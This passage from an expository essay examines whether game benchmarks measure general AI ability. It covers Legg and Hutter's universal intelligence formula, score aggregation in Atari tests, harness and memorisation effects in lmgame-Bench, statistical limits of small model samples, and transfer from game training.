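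Moufarek and Bolton give four reasons for choosing it. An agent would have to keep learning new skills without losing old ones, and remember far more than fits into a model's working context. It would also have to plan over weeks, months or even years, and deal with many other players who cooperate, compete and negotiate. At two hours of play a day, a month-long plan takes 60 hours, as long as 21,600 of the first SIMA's ten-second tasks, so SIMA 2's short memory would be a severe handicap.

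The research begins in an offline copy of the game, which keeps agents away from live players but also removes the human economy and diplomacy that make *EVE* unusual. The first stage can therefore test memory and planning better than dealings with people. The next stage would use *EVE Frontier*, a related game whose rules can change, and agents would enter *EVE Online* only once they were mature. So far this is a research plan, and Moufarek and Bolton report no results from an agent playing any of these games. The partnership's one finished product is a help system in which Gemini uses players' earlier questions and answers to guide newcomers.

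## What game scores say about general ability

A program's overall score across many games depends on which games the test includes and how much each one counts. Changing either can reverse the ranking of two programs, even if both play the same as before.

### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing the tasks by including every task that a computer program can describe. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express it as

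Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent, which chooses each action from everything that has happened so far |
| *μ* | One environment, such as a game, including the rewards it gives |
| *E* | All environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
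| *K*(*μ*) | The environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(*π*) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Capping the total reward at 1 makes a discount factor unnecessary. With a factor of 0.95 per step, an agent would barely plan more than 20 steps ahead, but some tasks need much longer plans.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If one game takes 100 bits to describe and another takes 110, the first counts 1,024 times as much. Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

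Deep Blue would have a very low universal intelligence. It gets a high reward in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, would score higher.

Nobody can calculate an exact score on the universal intelligence measure, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", so a program can keep getting closer to the value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

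The weights are also less objective than they look, because the length of a program depends on its language, or more precisely on the *reference machine* that runs it. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, but ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Researchers have looked for a "natural" machine, for example one that other machines can imitate with a short program. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this approach only moves the arbitrary choice to the machine used for comparison.

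Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the result, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The cut-off depends on the reference machine, but because the weights have a finite sum, environments beyond some level of complexity must together count for very little.

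### From all environments to games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, turned the formula into a test that someone could run. They replaced the set of all computable environments with the games that a particular game description language can express. They also replaced the incomputable *K* with

*K*(*μ*) = *l*(*μ*) + log *τ*(*μ*),

where *l* is the length of the game's description and *τ* is the time a computer needs to run it. If the logarithm is to base 2, the weight 2^(−*K*) equals 2^(−*l*) / *τ*, so a game that takes twice as long to run counts half as much.

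The tester draws games at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and averages the agent's results. Short, fast games come up more often, so the average needs no further weighting. Testing can stop at any time, and more games make the estimate more accurate.

In each game, the agent has a fixed amount of time and decides when to stop practising and start playing for its score. Practice results don't count, so the agent can experiment freely and gains nothing by hiding its skill at first. Schaul and colleagues preferred to let the game continue while the agent thinks, which is harder than the Mario tests that pause the game.

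The description language now plays the role of the reference machine. Noughts and crosses takes two pages in the language of the General Game Playing competition but six lines in Ludi, a language made for board games. Suppose one language describes a maze game in 10 bits and a card game in 13, so that the maze counts eight times as much. Program A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 at cards, while program B scores 0.2 and 0.8. A's weighted average is (8 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 9 ≈ 0.81, and B's is 0.27. If another language needs 13 bits for the maze and 10 for the card game, A's average is 0.19 and B's is 0.73.

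Many random games would also be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues reply that such games leave the ranking unchanged, because all reasonable agents get the same result in them. But these games make the test less efficient. If only 5% of games separate good agents from bad ones, a sample of 100 contains about five useful games.

### When the mean and the median disagree

Even after choosing the games, a tester has to combine scores on very different scales. Atari researchers usually convert each one to a human-normalised score, which *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as

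(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Random play scores 0% and the human reference player scores 100%. The example below uses two invented programs and the real reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

| | *Breakout* | *Pong* | *Ms. Pac-Man* | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | −20.7 | 307.3 | | |
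| Professional human player | 30.5 | 14.6 | 6,951.6 | | |
| Program A, points | 289.7 | −10.1 | 1,636 | | |
| Program B, points | 24.7 | 11.1 | 4,958 | | |
| Program A, normalised | 1,000% | 30% | 20% | 350% | 30% |
| Program B, normalised | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

A has a much higher mean than B but a much lower median. If the tester caps every score at 100%, A's mean falls to 50% and B wins. On the geometric mean, which Ying and colleagues used for AI GameStore, A leads by 84% to 80%. The choice of games matters just as much. Without *Breakout*, B wins on every measure. If the tester instead replaced *Pong* with another game in which A scored 1,000%, A would win on the median too.

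In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), one learning method had a far higher mean score than the others entirely because of its score in *Zaxxon*, a spaceship game. The median avoids this problem but has others. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) notes that a program can score zero in nearly half the games without lowering its median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that developers can raise the median by adjusting their program for the games near the middle of its results.

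Many researchers now use the interquartile mean, which *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) describes as the average of the middle half of the results. It is steadier than the other two, but it discards the worst quarter, where a lack of generality would show most clearly. The full list of scores is more informative about general ability than any of these averages.

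A large collection of games may also contain less variety than its size suggests. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses a method that estimates a program's median score over 57 Atari games from three of them, *Battle Zone*, *Name This Game* and *Phoenix*. If three games are enough for a good estimate, many of the others must measure much the same thing.

### Six games with and without help

Almost any low score is open to the objection that the model understood the game but could not read the screen or remember its last move. If so, a better interface should greatly improve the same model's score. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with aids that can be switched on and off separately. The detailed results come from the paper's first version (2025), which covered 13 models.

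| Game | What the player does | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban* | Pushes boxes onto targets | Boxes in place before the first deadlock |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Runs and jumps through levels | Distance covered with three lives |
| *Tetris* | Fits falling blocks into rows | One point per block and ten per cleared row |
| *2048* | Slides and merges numbered tiles | 10 × log₂ of the total value merged |
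| *Candy Crush* | Swaps sweets to line up matching ones | Sweets cleared in 50 moves |
| *Ace Attorney* | Finds contradictions in court testimony | Correct decisions before the fifth mistake |

The perception module replaces or supplements the picture with text. For the four grid games, it reads the positions of the pieces directly from the game. For Mario and *Ace Attorney*, OpenAI's model o3 describes the screen. The memory module supplies recent positions and moves, along with a short reflection by o3 on what went wrong. Another model's score with the harness therefore partly reflects o3's ability.

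The next table gives scores without and with the harness. Most are averages of three runs, but o3 played only once.

| Player | *Sokoban* | Mario | *Tetris* | *2048* | *Candy Crush* | *Ace Attorney* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 → 8 | 1,955 → 3,445 | 31 → 42 | 128 → 128 | 106 → 647 | 8 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 → 4.3 | 1,025 → 1,498 | 12 → 23 | 121 → 117 | 177 → 416 | 8 → 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 1,430 → 1,419 | 13 → 16 | 114 → 113 | 126 → 484 | 3 → 7 |
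| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 1,028 → 2,047 | 15 → 14 | 70 → 107 | 59 → 147 | 0 → 0 |
| Random play | 0 | 987 | 10 | 100 | 117 | 0 |

Models failed to beat random play in 40% of cases without the harness and in about 13% with it. The average improvement was statistically significant in every game except Mario, where results varied too much from run to run. The scale affects how large these gains look. In *2048*, the average score rose by 22%, but the scale is logarithmic, so the models typically merged more than three times as much.

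The kind of help that raised scores varied by game. In *Sokoban*, the text board alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 box to 6, while memory alone made no difference. In *2048*, memory alone raised GPT-4o from 70 to 107. Without help, GPT-4o scored well below random play, probably because the game ends after ten consecutive moves that change nothing. A model with no memory may keep trying the same blocked direction, whereas a random player soon tries another.

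The interface therefore explains a large part of some low scores, as it did in ARC-AGI-3 and in the sensorium effect in *Civilization*, but it cannot explain them all. GPT-4o still placed no boxes in *Sokoban* when it had the exact position of every piece. In Mario, the game paused for each answer, yet *Lmgame Bench*, a set of conference slides by Hu, Huo and colleagues, describes models that correctly planned to jump over a pipe but then chose the wrong length of jump. The harness may have contributed to that mistake, because it sent only one image after each action, so a model with Mario in mid-air could not see how high he had already jumped.

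### Walkthroughs in the training data

A model may score highly because it has already read the game's solution. If memory explains high scores, the models that remember a game's text best should play it best, and scores should fall when testers disguise the game or replace it with a new one.

Hu and colleagues tested the first prediction with *Ace Attorney*, whose scripts fans have published online. They asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from two cases, and measured how similar the results were to the originals. o3's versions scored 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.60 between the two real scripts. Models that came closer to the originals also tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77, although the best player, o1, ranked fourth in similarity. This suggests memorisation but does not prove it, since a stronger model may both remember more and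 reason better.

The team then replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", rewrote the background and the important contradictions, and told the models to explain their reasoning. *lmgame-Bench* concludes that the correlation "disappears", but among the six models tested it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. With so few models, a correlation of 0.62 is not statistically significant, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.95. The disguise may have reduced the effect of memorisation, but there is not enough evidence that it eliminated the effect. The team also reports that the new ranking matched the quality of the models' reasoning, but that quality was judged by o3, one of the six models.

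The team shuffled the first ten frames of Mario's opening level and asked models to put them in order. The best accuracy was 31%, against 9% for guessing. A model could order the frames by remembering the level or by working out which way Mario was moving, so the test is hard to interpret. The models' written descriptions of the opening level are better evidence against memorisation, because they resembled it less than a description of the second level did.

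The team did not test the four grid games for contamination because the games have too many possible positions for a model to have memorised. But a model can learn a strategy without having seen the exact position. Guides to *2048* recommend keeping the highest tile in a corner, and the team included this advice in its instructions to the models.

New games avoid the problem more directly. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had o1 invent and code 1,000 two-player games. They trained opponents by self-play and kept the 126 games that worked and in which one trained program could reliably beat another. Given the rules, ordinary language models won 7% to 10% of their games against these opponents, and models trained to reason at length won 31% to 36%. These models are now old. The study also did not compare the new games with famous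 ones, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from novelty.

Keeping only the games that worked also changed what the test measured, because the mix of games came to depend partly on what o1 could code without mistakes. Combat games fell from 31% of the original set to 9% of the final one, while number games rose from 20% to 37%, probably because number games are easier to program.

By late 2026, memorised walkthroughs could no longer explain all the good results, because the best models had mastered ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, which had no public walkthroughs.

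### What eight models can establish

If games measure general ability, game scores should correlate with results on other tests. Hu and colleagues compared how eight models ranked on their games and on 20 established benchmarks, in subjects from physics to word puzzles. Rankings on *Sokoban* correlated most strongly with those in mathematics and coding, *Candy Crush* with coding, and *Ace Attorney* with language. Rankings on *Tetris* and *2048* correlated with those on tests of pattern recognition. The team left *Super Mario Bros.* out of the main analysis because its scores were unstable.

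These results are plausible, but eight models are far too few to establish them. An observed correlation of 0.7 between eight pairs of ranks is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.94. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks also produces 100 correlations, and about five of them would look significant by chance even if no game were related to any benchmark.

The models are not independent examples either, since four of the eight come from OpenAI and two are versions of Claude. Newer reasoning models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on *Sokoban* and mathematics could rise together even if the two share no particular skill. Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*.

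The team also tried to predict each game's ranking from five categories of benchmark: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ranking in *Sokoban* and 0.83 to 0.86 in *Tetris*, *Ace Attorney* and *Candy Crush*. But the formula has six adjustable numbers, five weights and a constant, and only eight models to fit. With *p* meaningless predictors and *n* models, an ordinary fit gives on average

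*r*² = *p* / (*n* − 1) = 5/7,

or a correlation of about 0.85. The team did not allow negative weights, which makes a good fit by chance less likely, but such a high correlation is still weak evidence.

The weights also change with the choice of categories. In the first analysis, mathematics was by far the most important factor in *2048*. When the team replaced language and physics with factual knowledge and puzzles, the weight of mathematics fell to zero and puzzles took its place. The published table of rankings also contains an evident mistake, since it places GPT-4o first and o3 seventh on a mathematics test. Reversing the order does not fix this, because it would put the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Readers therefore cannot easily check the calculations.

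StarSkirmish had the same problem with nine models. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Does practice at one game help elsewhere?

A training experiment is better evidence than a correlation, because it changes one thing and measures the effect. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either a simplified *Sokoban* with one box or *Tetris* on a four-by-four board. They then tested it on other tasks, including Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in the right order, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a particular product.

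| Success rate (%) | Before training | After *Sokoban* | After *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| *Tetris*, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

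Training a model on *Sokoban* nearly doubled its success rate in *Tetris* and more than tripled it in the grid version of Blocksworld. The training did not help with the same Blocksworld puzzles written in words, which suggests that the model had improved more at reading and using grids than at planning in general. The model did not improve at mathematics, and it got worse at database queries.

Much of the rise in WebShop success from 7.0% to 19.1% may have come from the model getting used to a fixed format that required it to write out its thoughts before each action. Without this requirement, the untrained model succeeded 37.9% of the time, twice as often as the trained model did with it. Training on *Sokoban* without written thoughts raised the success rate to 43.8%. The Blocksworld gain is harder to explain this way, because the untrained model reached only 12.8% in its best format.

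Skill learned in games can evidently carry over to similar tasks, as *Orak*'s training results also suggested. There is much less evidence that it carries over to very different ones, and SIMA 2 became worse at coding, mathematics and science after training on games.

### When the rules can change

All the games in these tests have rules that are fixed or change only in ways the designer has programmed. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, argue that this makes the games poor preparation for the real world. A player who rolls a die does not know the result but knows the odds, and can learn what an unfamiliar move does by trying it. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, a term from economics, nobody has a basis for calculating the odds, because the possible events are themselves unknown.

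Samothrakis and colleagues define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one in which the rules, the rewards, the available actions and what the player can see may change abruptly at any time. In their example, a chess rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reports a related argument by Lehman and colleagues that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning excludes this kind of uncertainty from the start.

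Legg and Hutter's formula includes a game whose rules change on move 30, because a program can still describe that game. They pointed out, in a similar example, that Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless without human help. But a real test can include only the changes that somebody has thought of.

If Samothrakis and colleagues are right, programs that do well under fixed rules should fail when the rules change without warning. They propose a two-stage test. After learning Mario, for example, an agent would first face new levels and fan-made variations, then have to play *Pac-Man* after seeing only about five to ten demonstration games. It would have no simulator, so it could not search for good moves. They did not test any game-playing agents.

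Older results fit their prediction. In GVGAI, for example, a DQN network lost most of its skill on a new level of the same game. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the broader claim that AI systems cannot adapt to unfamiliar rules from little experience. But its players expect to discover rules and can use what they learned in earlier levels. A more direct test would let a model master one of these games, then secretly reverse the effect of a key mid-level. Comparing the number of extra actions the model needed with the number people needed would measure how well it copes with an unannounced change.

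### Useful models that play badly

A company that wants software written has little reason to care whether a model can finish a level of Mario. In AI GameStore, one model wrote games that a stronger model then played badly. If usefulness at work and skill at games are largely separate, game scores should add little to what ordinary tests already predict about how well a model does a job.

The available evidence does not settle whether game scores predict performance in jobs. Game scores agreed with coding benchmarks in both *lmgame-Bench* and StarSkirmish, but doing well on a coding benchmark is not the same as doing well in a job, and both studies tested too few models. According to the announcement of *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of text adventures, models that succeed on knowledge tests do not always succeed on tasks where they have to explore and act. Games might therefore help predict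 performance in jobs that involve long sequences of actions, even if they add nothing for jobs that consist of separate questions.

Researchers could give several dozen models the same games, general tests and real assignments, such as a week of bookkeeping with unexpected problems. They could then check whether adding the game scores predicts performance on the assignments better than the general tests alone. The models would need to come from many developers, since a dozen versions from one company would provide little more information than a few.
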